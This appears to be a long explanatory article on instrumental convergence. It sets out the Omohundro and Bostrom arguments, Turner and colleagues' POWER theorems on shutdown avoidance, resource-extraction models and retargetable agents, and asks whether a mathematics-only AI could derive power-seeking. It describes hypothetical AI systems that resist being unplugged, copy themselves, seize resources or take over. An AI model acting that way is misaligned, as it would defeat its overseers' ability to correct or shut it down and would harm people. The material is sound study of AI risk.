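# Deriving instrumental convergence and power-seeking from first-principles mathematics

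## The claim that most goals favour power, and the question about a mathematics-only system

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, which are things an agent values for their own sake. A goal that an agent pursues because it helps to reach a further goal is called an instrumental subgoal. The claim matters to AI safety researchers because, if it holds, they can predict something about a system without knowing its final goals.

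In an early illustration, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. As Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) recount in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, citing a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the machine might rationally turn the planet, along with everyone on it, into computing resources. In a later retelling, the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and exterminates humanity along the way. Neither version requires malice or a strange goal. Searching for a proof takes computation, computation takes matter, and the machine's goal gives no weight to other uses of that matter.

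In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with help from the company's AI model, Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof does not refute the thought experiment, which concerns a machine that is free to choose its means and can carry them out in the physical world.

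Minsky's machine has a purely mathematical goal, but it also knows about the physical world. A machine that knew only mathematics would not know that there was a planet to convert. However, researchers have since turned parts of the convergence claim into theorems, which such a machine might discover.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in early 2008, that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. On his account, goal-seeking systems will model their own operation and improve themselves. They will also protect their utility function (the rule that scores how desirable each outcome is) from modification, guard themselves against harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

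Omohundro's recurring example is a robot built to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the published transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, the robot resists anyone who tries to unplug it, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and steals resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the case for self-protection to the claim that a player whose goal is good chess should try to stay on, because it will play no chess once it is turned off.

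The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that one can identify several instrumental values that would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists five kinds:

- self-preservation, since an agent that is still around can keep working towards its goal;
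- goal-content integrity, since an agent will work for its present goals later only if it still has them;
- cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning tends to produce better decisions;
- better technology;
- more resources.

Bostrom qualifies several of these subgoals. Software that can make exact duplicates of itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, so preserving its goal may matter more than preserving the program. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that acts on the will. He points out that filing a tax return is a convergent subgoal for people in modern societies, but nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it.

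The word "power" became central to the discussion only after Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that it plays little explicit role in either paper, though many of the means they list naturally count as forms of power. Power here is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so an agent gains it by acquiring money, for example, and loses it by being physically restrained.

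Bostrom's definition joins two claims with the word "implying", and they need different support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them into Goal Realization, the claim that certain means would raise the chances of success for many goals in many situations, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent usually has several goals at once, and a means that serves one may conflict with the others. Many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit also assume that an AI system has goals and optimises for them, which someone would have to show for the system in question. Even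 if Goal Pursuit is true, it does not establish how much power an agent would seek or how much it would harm others to get it.

Thorstad notes that many later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows. The narrower definition is more useful because it covers only the part that mathematics can settle. Goal Realization can be proved or refuted once "goal", "situation" and "wide range" have exact meanings, whereas Goal Pursuit is a prediction about how real systems behave.

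### A small model of choice

Most of the theorems define those words exactly using a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of reaching each state after taking a given action in a given state, and a reward for every state.

Suppose there are five states: a start, a corridor, room A, room B, and an off state. At the start, the agent can either "stop", which takes it to the off state permanently, or "go on", which takes it to the corridor. From the corridor, it must enter one of the two rooms and stay there forever. Each action in this example has a certain outcome, but in general an action may lead to different states with different probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "go on, then enter room A".

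The reward function plays the part of the goal. Let the off state carry a reward of 5, room A a reward of 6, and the other states nothing, and let the agent collect the reward of the state it is in at every step. Both rewards then add up without limit, so the model needs some way to compare them. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Stopping is then worth

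5γ + 5γ² + 5γ³ + … = 5γ / (1 − γ),

while going on to room A, which costs one empty step in the corridor, is worth

6γ² + 6γ³ + … = 6γ² / (1 − γ).

A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more expected reward. Going on is optimal when 6γ exceeds 5, that is, when γ is above 5/6. Changing γ changes the weight the agent gives to future reward but not its goal. Stopping is better when γ is 0.5, by 5 to 3, and going on is better when γ is 0.9, by 48.6 to 45.

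If we fix γ very close to 1, only the final resting place matters, and we can vary the goal instead. There are three resting places: off, room A and room B. Any three different rewards can be assigned to them in six ways. The highest reward falls on the off state in two of these cases and on one of the rooms in the other four, so going on is optimal for twice as many of these goals as stopping. The corridor is worth entering in all four, although it carries no reward itself. Turner and colleagues prove a far more general result of this kind, under conditions on the structure of the environment.

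The count is a case of Goal Realization. It concerns the six goals, and an agent with either of the two goals that reward the off state most will still stop. To predict what a particular machine will do, someone has to know, or guess, how it got its goal.

The labels don't affect the calculation. "Off" is a state that leads only to itself, and the arithmetic would be the same if it were called *s*₅. Someone who had never heard of a computer or a switch could set up the model, do the count and generalise it.

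### Why anyone would want a system that knows only mathematics

A mathematics-only system is an AI system whose training data and tasks contain only mathematics. Its data would include definitions, theorems, proofs and problems, but nothing about who wrote them or what kind of machine was being trained on them. Claude is skilled at proofs, but it is a general-purpose language model whose training text also covers people, computers and AI.

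Such a system could do valuable work, and other people could use the work without trusting its source. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a large-scale example. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Several independent checking programs confirmed Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean within about a day. They ran on an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not have affected them. A reader of a report on economics or biology has no comparable protection against a clever and untrustworthy author.

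Another attraction of a mathematics-only system is that its ignorance of the world might make it safer. To resist a shutdown, a system presumably needs to know that it runs on a computer, that the computer has an off switch, and that people might use it. Keeping such facts out of a system's training data and inputs to make it safer is a form of knowledge restriction.

This proposal differs from giving a system a harmless goal, which Bostrom argues would not make it safe. He gives the example of an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, and argues that in many situations it would have reason to acquire physical resources without limit and to eliminate threats to itself. If he is right, a purely mathematical goal gives no protection on its own, and any safety a mathematics-only system offers must come from limits on what it knows and can do.

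Omohundro's argument is harder to apply to a mathematics-only system. In his 2008 talk he named theorem provers among the designs that face the same pressures as any other. But he had just defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal "by taking actions in the world", and a program that searches for proofs may take no such actions, or at least none that its search covers. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, criticises extending the argument to goal-seeking systems of the kind already in use. Some doubt is fair, because a chess program searches over positions on a board and no sequence of legal moves can prevent someone from unplugging it, so Omohundro's robot would have to be more than a chess program to do what he describes.

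Bostrom, however, holds that an agent becomes more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons as its intelligence grows, other things being equal. People disagree about whether getting better at mathematics counts as the relevant kind of growth. Williams quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who called a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Williams also considers the possibility that the intelligence behind such a proof does not generalise far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and programming. A mathematics-only system would be the extreme case, since it would be very strong in mathematics and know nothing of other domains.

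### Five steps from a theorem to an action

Could such a system work out for itself that most goals favour power, and then start to seek power? That question has five parts.

1. The system has to derive the result. It must prove that, in some class of models, choices that keep options open are optimal for most reward functions, or at least come to rely on that being so.

2. It has to recognise that the result concerns agents. In the formalism a policy is a function from states to actions, and both are only sets. The reading on which someone is choosing, and on which a state that leads only to itself resembles death or shutdown, comes from outside the formalism.

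3. It has to see that it is one such agent. This is a matter of self-location, a system's knowledge of which thing in the world, or in a formal model, it is. A complete theory of agents may contain no line that picks out the reader.

4. It has to know its actual options. "Go on" and "stop" are easy to find in a model with five states. A system that produces lines of proof would need to know which lines, if any, make its own shutdown less likely.

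5. It has to be disposed to act on all this. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, and it is distinct from knowing that the act would be useful. Bostrom cites David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action without some desire. One need not accept Hume's view in general to see the gap: a mathematician can prove theorems about the best strategy in poker and never place a bet.

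Each step needs its own evidence. AI's record in mathematics helps us judge whether a system could derive the result, but hardly helps us judge whether it could locate itself in the world. An experiment in which a language model schemes to avoid a shutdown may reveal much about that model's dispositions. But the model was trained on text about computers, shutdowns and very probably instrumental convergence, so the experiment cannot show that a system without such training would reach the point of scheming. A proof that most reward functions favour continuing to operate is not evidence for any of the last three steps.

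A system can also acquire this behaviour through training. Turner and colleagues mention Atari video games, in which avoiding virtual death helps an agent both to complete the game and to satisfy a reward for curiosity. An agent can learn to stay alive by trial and error, without using a theorem or knowing what it is. A mathematics-only system that never got past the second step might still pick up a habit of preserving options or hoarding computation if its training happened to reward that habit.

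## The theorem that optimal policies tend to keep options open

A mathematics-only system would need an exact statement to prove in order to derive instrumental convergence. Turner and colleagues gave one in the version of their paper published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their theorems extend the earlier count of six goals to every reward function on any finite Markov decision process with a suitable symmetry.

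"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" was partly a response to a dispute. Some researchers expected capable agents to seek power whatever their objective, while others thought this fear came from attributing human instincts to machines. In the theorems, the tendency comes from the structure of the environment, so the agent needs no such instinct.

### Policies as lists of visits

The paper's main example has a start state with three ways out. One action leads straight to a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Going left leads through a passage to a pair of states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay at L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must return to L1. The right side is the same, except that the agent can stay at either of its two states, R1 and R2.

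To compare the two sides without fixing a goal, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by the visits it produces. Start the policy in some state and count its visits to every state, giving a visit *t* steps from now a weight of γ to the power *t*. This gives a list with one number for each state, which is the policy's visit distribution:

f = e(s₀) + γ e(s₁) + γ² e(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the states the agent passes through, and e(s) is a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state. If the environment is random, the formula uses expected visits.

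With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts at L1 and stays there makes 10 weighted visits to L1. An agent that starts at L1 and alternates between L1 and L2 makes about 5.26 to L1 and 4.74 to L2. The total is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so policies differ only in how they divide the visits among states.

The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of its visits to each state multiplied by the reward there. This separates the environment from the goal, because the set of visit distributions available from a state s, written F(s), depends only on the environment, and the goal enters only through the reward function, a list with one number for each state. The optimal value of s is the largest sum that any visit distribution in F(s) can give.

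Some policies are irrelevant to this maximum. A policy is non-dominated if, for at least one reward function and one discount rate, it earns strictly more than every policy with a different visit distribution. Alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated, because the agent would earn at least as much by staying in the state with the higher reward, or in either one if their rewards are equal. Alternating between L1 and L2 is non-dominated, because an agent at L1 has no other way to collect the reward at L2. For every reward function, at least one non-dominated policy is optimal, so the proofs can ignore the dominated ones.

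### POWER

The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent that starts there can do at one goal. Since power is the ability to achieve many goals, an obvious measure of it is the average optimal value over many of them, but this average has two defects. It includes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, over which the agent has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the total number of weighted visits does. Their measure, POWER, corrects both:

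POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the optimal value for the reward function R, and E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the present state's reward. The remaining rewards begin one step later, so their weights add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front divides by this sum. POWER is therefore an average reward per step, starting from the next step, for an agent that always acts optimally for whichever goal it has.

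Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At the terminal state the agent has no choice and receives that state's reward forever, so POWER there is the mean of one draw, 1/2.

At R1 the agent can stay or move to R2 and settle there, so it receives the larger of two draws forever. Two independent draws both fall below a number x with probability x². The larger draw therefore has probability density 2x, and its mean is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. The same calculation gives a mean of n/(n + 1) for the largest of n draws, so each further option adds less than the one before.

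L1 falls between the two. On the next step the agent can have the better of L1 and L2, which is worth 2/3 on average. On the step after that it will be at L1 whichever it chose, and L1 is worth 1/2 on average. The pattern then repeats. Each second step counts γ times as much as the step before it, so

POWER(L1, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ),

which is about 0.588 when γ is 0.9. As γ falls towards 0, this rises to 2/3, the same as at R1, because an agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by having to leave L2 afterwards. As γ rises towards 1, it falls to 7/12.

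For a patient agent, a step that it can immediately undo barely changes POWER, whereas a step into a terminal state, which it cannot undo, may change POWER a great deal. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, and all rewards lie between b and c, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

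An action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has at least as much POWER on average. But POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to be in the terminal state, no state has more POWER than the terminal state. The right side therefore can't offer more POWER than the left for every distribution, and the theorems require a precise definition of what it means to do so for "most" distributions.

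### What "most" means

Permuting a reward function means reassigning the same rewards to different states. The function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that such permutations can produce. A function that gives a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has one member in its orbit for each state. A function that gives every state the same reward has only itself in its orbit.

Turner and colleagues compare their definition of "most" to a vote within each orbit. Each reward function in the orbit votes for the side it makes strictly better, and abstains if it makes the two sides equal. An inequality holds for most reward functions if the favoured side gets at least as many votes as the other in every orbit. A tie is enough, so "most" can mean exactly half of the votes, which is weaker than the ordinary sense of the word. The definition is stronger in another respect, because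 the favoured side cannot lose in any orbit, however unusual the rewards.

The earlier count of six goals was a vote of this kind. Here it is in full, with the off state as the left end state, the two rooms as the right end states, and rewards of 1, 2 and 3:

| Left end state | First right end state | Second right end state | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
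| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

Four of the six arrangements favour right, and two favour left. Swapping the reward of the left end state with that of the first right end state turns the two arrangements that favour left into the third and fourth rows. Swapping it with that of the second right end state turns them into the last two rows. Either swap alone shows that at least as many arrangements favour right as left, and the two together show that twice as many do. Turner and colleagues suspected that environments with more such swaps give stronger incentives in general, but left this question open in the 2021 paper.

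The definition also covers uncertainty about the goal. An orbit can consist of probability distributions over reward functions, with each permutation changing which states get which rewards. If the rewards of all states are independent draws from the same distribution, as in the uniform example, permuting them leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, so a claim holds for most of the orbit exactly when it holds for that member.

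Each majority result compares only two states. Under most distributions, the terminal state has no more POWER than L1, and under most distributions, L1 has no more than R1. It doesn't follow that most distributions put all three states in that order, because the two majorities may consist of different distributions.

### Why swapping labels proves the result

The proof for the general case uses the same swap. Suppose that a relabelling of the states turns every option on the left into an option on the right, and that it works by exchanging pairs of states, so that doing it twice restores the original labels. The right side then contains a copy of the left and may contain more.

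Take a reward function R that makes the left strictly better, and let R′ be the function with the labels swapped. Write Left(R) for the best value available on the left under R, and similarly for the others. Then

Left(R′) ≤ Right(R) < Left(R) ≤ Right(R′).

The middle inequality is the assumption that R favours left. The last holds because the copied options on the right earn under R′ exactly what the originals on the left earned under R. The right side can therefore do at least as well as the left did, and perhaps better if it has options outside the copy. The first holds because the options on the left earn under R′ what their copies on the right earned under R, which can't be more than the most the right side could earn under R. Together, the three inequalities show that R′ makes the right strictly better.

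The swap therefore turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Different functions stay different after the swap, because swapping again recovers the originals. So each orbit has at least as many members that favour right as favour left.

For example, if a reward function gives 1 to L1 and L2 and 0 everywhere else, L1 has value 1/(1 − γ) and R1 has value 0. The swap exchanges these two values.

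The argument uses only maxima, permutations and counting, so, like the earlier count, it doesn't depend on the names of the states. The reasoning is short given the idea of comparing reward functions within orbits. The harder part was arguably choosing that comparison and a definition of power that fits it.

### Results for every discount rate

By Proposition 6.6 of the paper, if the options at state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded distributions of reward, at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse statement fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so at least some orbits give s a strict majority. In the example, moving from R1 to R2 and staying there is such an option for R1.

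Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at the same state. Suppose the options that remain after taking action *a* contain a copy of those that remain after taking action *b*. The proposition then has two parts, each with a further condition:

- If the agent can't return to its present state after taking *b*, then *a* seeks at least as much POWER as *b* for most bounded distributions.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond *a* and *b* only by taking one of these two actions now, or an action with identical effects, then *a* is at least as likely to be optimal as *b* for most distributions.

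Both parts hold at every discount rate. Here too, an extra non-dominated option after *a* rules out the reverse statements for γ strictly between 0 and 1. The second condition prevents the swap from changing the value of any third course of action. If a third course of action led into the same states, exchanging their rewards would change its value too, and it might then beat both *a* and *b*.

Turner gave an everyday example in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Someone who wants to buy various things can phone a friend to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. Ending the friendship leaves the person's other options unchanged but removes whatever the friend could have helped with. The paper has a similar example, of a robot crossing a room that contains a vase, which shows that keeping options open can be harmless. Proposition 6.9 suggests that optimal policies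 tend not to break the vase immediately, because doing so removes options and adds none.

The condition about copies is strict. Turner called it "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" in the interview. The earlier model with a corridor doesn't meet it, because no relabelling can turn the one-step route to the off state into the two-step route to a room. Proposition 6.9 therefore doesn't apply to that model, but it would if the off state had an empty corridor of its own, since the swap could then exchange the corridors as well as the end states.

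### The long run and shutdown

The requirement becomes much easier to meet when the agent cares only about its average reward per step over an unlimited future. The length of the route then makes no difference, because only the states where the agent spends its time in the long run matter. Turner and colleagues describe each long-run outcome by the fraction of time the agent spends in each state, which they call a recurrent state distribution. An agent that settles at R1 spends all its time there, and one that alternates between L1 and L2 spends half its time in each.

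Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run outcomes available from the same state. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, and no state that appears in either set appears in a non-dominated outcome outside both sets. Then, for most reward distributions, a policy with the highest average reward is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. The reverse is false if the larger set has a non-dominated outcome outside the copy. The corridor model meets these conditions, with the two rooms as the larger set and the off state as the smaller.

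Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can remain forever. Suppose the agent can reach two such states. For most distributions, the best long-run outcome is at least as likely to lie outside the first state as in it. If there is a third such state, the reverse does not hold. The proof swaps the rewards of the first two states. The rest of the environment doesn't have to be symmetrical, because the corollary compares remaining in the first state with all other outcomes together.

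The corollary holds for every resting place, so it doesn't single out shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room. Robots with the highest average reward tend not to idle at that particular spot, but they may well pass through it.

Shutdown differs because models of a task often represent it as a terminal state, which the robot can't leave. A robot that would do best to end up elsewhere must therefore never shut down. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such environments, policies with the highest average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

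The effect can be far stronger than the guarantee of at least half. Suppose a robot eventually settles in one of 1,000 possible states, one of which is "off". If all the rewards differ, the off state has the highest reward in exactly one of every thousand arrangements of the rewards across the states. Avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 999.

The paper's larger illustration is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but discard the usual score, so that any reward function is possible. The player stands where a step to the left means being eaten by a ghost and ending in a terminal "game over" state that shows the final position. Moving in other directions can lead to thousands of other long-run outcomes that the player can't reach by going left. The corollary therefore implies that policies with the highest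 average reward tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions have nothing to do with points. On AXRP, Turner described how swapping the reward for dying to this ghost with the reward for dying on level 53 turns a goal that favoured dying now into one that favours survival.

This conclusion depends on how the model represents the end of a game. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen. Turner conceded that agents that maximize average reward would then have no particular tendency to stay alive. Such an agent gives no weight to anything before the final screen, so it doesn't matter when the screen appears. Filan said he wouldn't expect smart agents to behave this way. Turner agreed and suggested using a discount rate slightly below 1, so that the time before the end would count. Proposition 6.9 might then apply, but only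 if the environment has the exact symmetry it requires.

The same issue arises with a real machine. A model might have a single off state, or a separate one for each condition in which the machine could leave the world when someone turns it off. In the second model, the corollary still applies to each off state, but it no longer shows that the agent tends to avoid all of them. Showing that would require theorem 6.13, and the outcomes in which the machine keeps running would have to include a copy of the whole set of off states. The mathematics is sound in both models, so the disagreement would be about which one describes the machine.

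### When seeking POWER is a detour

POWER is an average of optimal values, but this definition doesn't guarantee that optimal policies tend to seek it. Turner and colleagues show this with a small environment in which rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and γ is 1. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. The northern state gives access to every non-dominated long-run outcome available from the other state, and more. Yet going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, while going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3.

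Turner explained on AXRP how this can happen. His example is someone who can teleport to anywhere on Earth except one place, and who could spend a moment upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade increases this person's power, but it wastes time for nearly every destination, so leaving at once is optimal for most goals. POWER averages how much the agent can get, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many. The probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is the best choice, regardless of how much better it is.

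The two measures agree at a fork where the branches lead to sets of long-run outcomes that share no states, and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common wherever actions are irreversible. Shutdown is an example, since it rules out every other outcome. Gathering resources may sometimes be more like upgrading the teleporter, because it takes time and many goals may not need the extra resources.

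### Limits of the proof

The theorems cover environments with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable. Irregular randomness in the environment can also break the exact symmetry. Turner said on AXRP that he would expect a slightly weaker conclusion to hold if one transition probability changed by 0.0001, but the paper doesn't prove this. The paper also doesn't show that its results for average reward extend to the probability that an action is optimal when γ is merely close to 1.

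Assuming optimality affects both the theorems and the meaning of POWER. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so an optimal agent has the power to win the lottery, though we wouldn't ordinarily say that a person has this power.

An appendix illustrates this with an environment that has an astronomical number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. The right offers more POWER because an optimal agent can choose from three end states there and only two on the left. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the third and fourth end states, so it will typically know of two end states on the left and only one on the right.

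Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and only the end state matters, this measure is 1/2 at the start for an agent that knows nothing and acts at random. It rises to 3/4 once the agent can reach three of the end states, and to 5/6 when it can reach all five. By this measure, the agent that has missed the rare actions gains more power by going left. Which action seeks power can therefore depend on what the agent knows about its options, and a theorem about optimal policies assumes that knowledge. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the central result to many kinds of agents that are not optimal.

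The count also weights every reward function in an orbit equally, but as the 2021 paper acknowledges, designers try to choose good reward functions rather than pick them at random.

The paper doesn't prove the most alarming form of the convergence claim, that agents will take resources from everyone else. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They describe this as an extrapolation from their results, and say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others. The model has only one decision-maker, and any other agents are part of the environment. A proof would need to model what other agents can do and how one agent's gain affects them.

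They also expect that agents with the highest average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". That condition matters because the corollary compares only outcomes the agent can reach. If none of a machine's actions affects whether someone turns it off, the theorem does not imply that it will favor some actions over others to avoid being turned off.

Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), goes further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. The theorems may support this prediction about the real world, but they do not prove it. The paper itself states that it does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner said on AXRP that the paper alone should not change anyone's view of real-world AI risk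 by much, because it deals with optimal policies in fully observable environments.

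## Theorems for agents that are not optimal or are modelled differently

The 2021 theorems cover only agents that act optimally, and they leave resource accumulation as a conjecture. Other proofs use different models to fill some of these gaps. The earliest concerns resources.

### Resources in a universe divided into regions

The physicist Frank Tipler suggested that a powerful agent would leave alone a part of the universe that it doesn't care about, because resources elsewhere are so abundant. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model for testing such claims.

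Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region and divides a pool of resources among them. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action may use up resources or yield new ones. A resource can be energy or matter, or a technology for turning one into the other. Each region contributes a term to the agent's utility that depends on the region's final state, and the agent follows a strategy that maximizes the sum of these terms.

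The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term never changes, so it has reason to act there only for resources it can use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in a region that may need some resources at first, but returns them all and yields new ones. Their informal example is building solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them.

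The main theorem states that every optimal strategy of an agent indifferent to a region extracts resources from it if two conditions hold. The region must offer a cheap lunch that the agent can start with resources it doesn't need elsewhere, and the proceeds must let the agent do better in the other regions than it ever could without them. To prove this, note that a strategy that extracts nothing from the region can do no better elsewhere than the best strategy available without the region's resources. By assumption, the proceeds make something better possible, and an indifferent agent loses nothing by changing the region. A further theorem extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region, provided its gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

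In the paper's toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it may give some regions more weight than others. Suppose it gives no weight to region H, which has three bits, and the only other region has three 0s. Without touching H, the agent can burn one 0 to flip another, ending with a single 1. If it burns all three bits in H, it can turn all three 0s into 1s.

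Giving H some weight doesn't preserve it either, because the agent then burns almost every bit in H or sets it to 1, whatever arrangement H's inhabitants might have preferred. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly conclude that the agent will trade and cooperate with others only while this gains it more than taking their resources by force.

This result requires neither symmetry nor a count of goals, but it makes strong assumptions about the environment. Only the final state matters, so time spent gathering resources carries no penalty. That rules out cases like the teleporter upgrade, in which extra power isn't worth the delay. The agent is also modelled as outside the universe it acts on, so a modeller can represent its death only by adding a rule that removes its useful actions when some region enters a certain state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not mathematically difficult.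 The theorems do not establish whether the Earth would be a "cheap lunch" for some future machine, which depends on facts about both.

### Retargetability instead of optimality

Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention that building agents that don't maximise anything might avoid instrumental convergence. A satisficer, an idea they trace to the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any option whose utility reaches a threshold. However, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that satisficers and many other imperfect agents still show a version of the tendency to keep options open.

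One approach treats an agent as a procedure that takes in a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of choosing each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. Retargetability is therefore a property of the procedure, or of the process that trains a policy, not of any single trained policy.

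Their first example is a simplified Pac-Man with three possible endings: death, a cherry and an apple. Death is the only member of A, and the two fruits make up B. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can go to the three endings in six ways, two for each value that death can have. An appendix to Turner and Tadepalli's paper works out what four kinds of agent would do:

| Agent | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 | Arrangements favouring survival and death |
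|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest utility | death | survival | survival | 4 and 2 |
| Picks the lowest utility | survival | survival | death | 4 and 2 |
| Picks at random, with odds that rise exponentially with utility | death | survival | survival | 4 and 2 |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 3 | tie | tie | survival | 2 and 0 |

Even an agent that seeks the worst outcome survives in most arrangements, because the worst outcome is more often one of the two fruits than death. The satisficer chooses at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. When death is one of them, exactly one fruit is too, so the odds of survival are even. The paper's caption says that two thirds of the arrangements favour survival for all four agents, but the paper's figures for the satisficer show two arrangements that favour survival and four ties. The satisficer still tends to survive, but less strongly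 than the caption suggests.

The general theorem uses several permutations at once. Suppose *n* permutations each turn every parameter favouring A into one favouring B, and they never produce the same parameter twice. Each parameter favouring A then has *n* counterparts favouring B, so every orbit contains at least *n* times as many parameters favouring B as favouring A. This answers the question the 2021 paper left open. If B contains 500 copies of A, in a precise sense, then B is the better set for at least 500 times as many reward functions as A is. The same ratio holds for any agent whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options, as long as the permutations leave the full set of options unchanged.

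The theorem does not apply to a procedure that ignores its parameter and always picks death, because such a procedure isn't retargetable. The parameter need not relate to reward. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1.

The counting argument's prediction also depends on whether the permutations rearrange rewards for actions or rewards for outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. At the start the player has five actions, one of which is to go down a ladder. Suppose the other four lead to death. If an agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, most reward functions make it die. If it instead chooses based on the outcomes it can reach, most reward functions may make it go down, because far more outcomes lie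 beyond the ladder.

The game also shows that an agent's competence affects whether changing the rewards can make it leave the first room. An agent that could reach any screen available after 1,000 steps, and chose the one with the highest reward, would leave the first room for most reward functions, because there are far more screens outside it. But DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items can redirect it to other rooms. A better algorithm might learn to fetch a sword from a nearby room. If it stays in the first room because a key there earns more than a sword, swapping the two rewards will make it leave.

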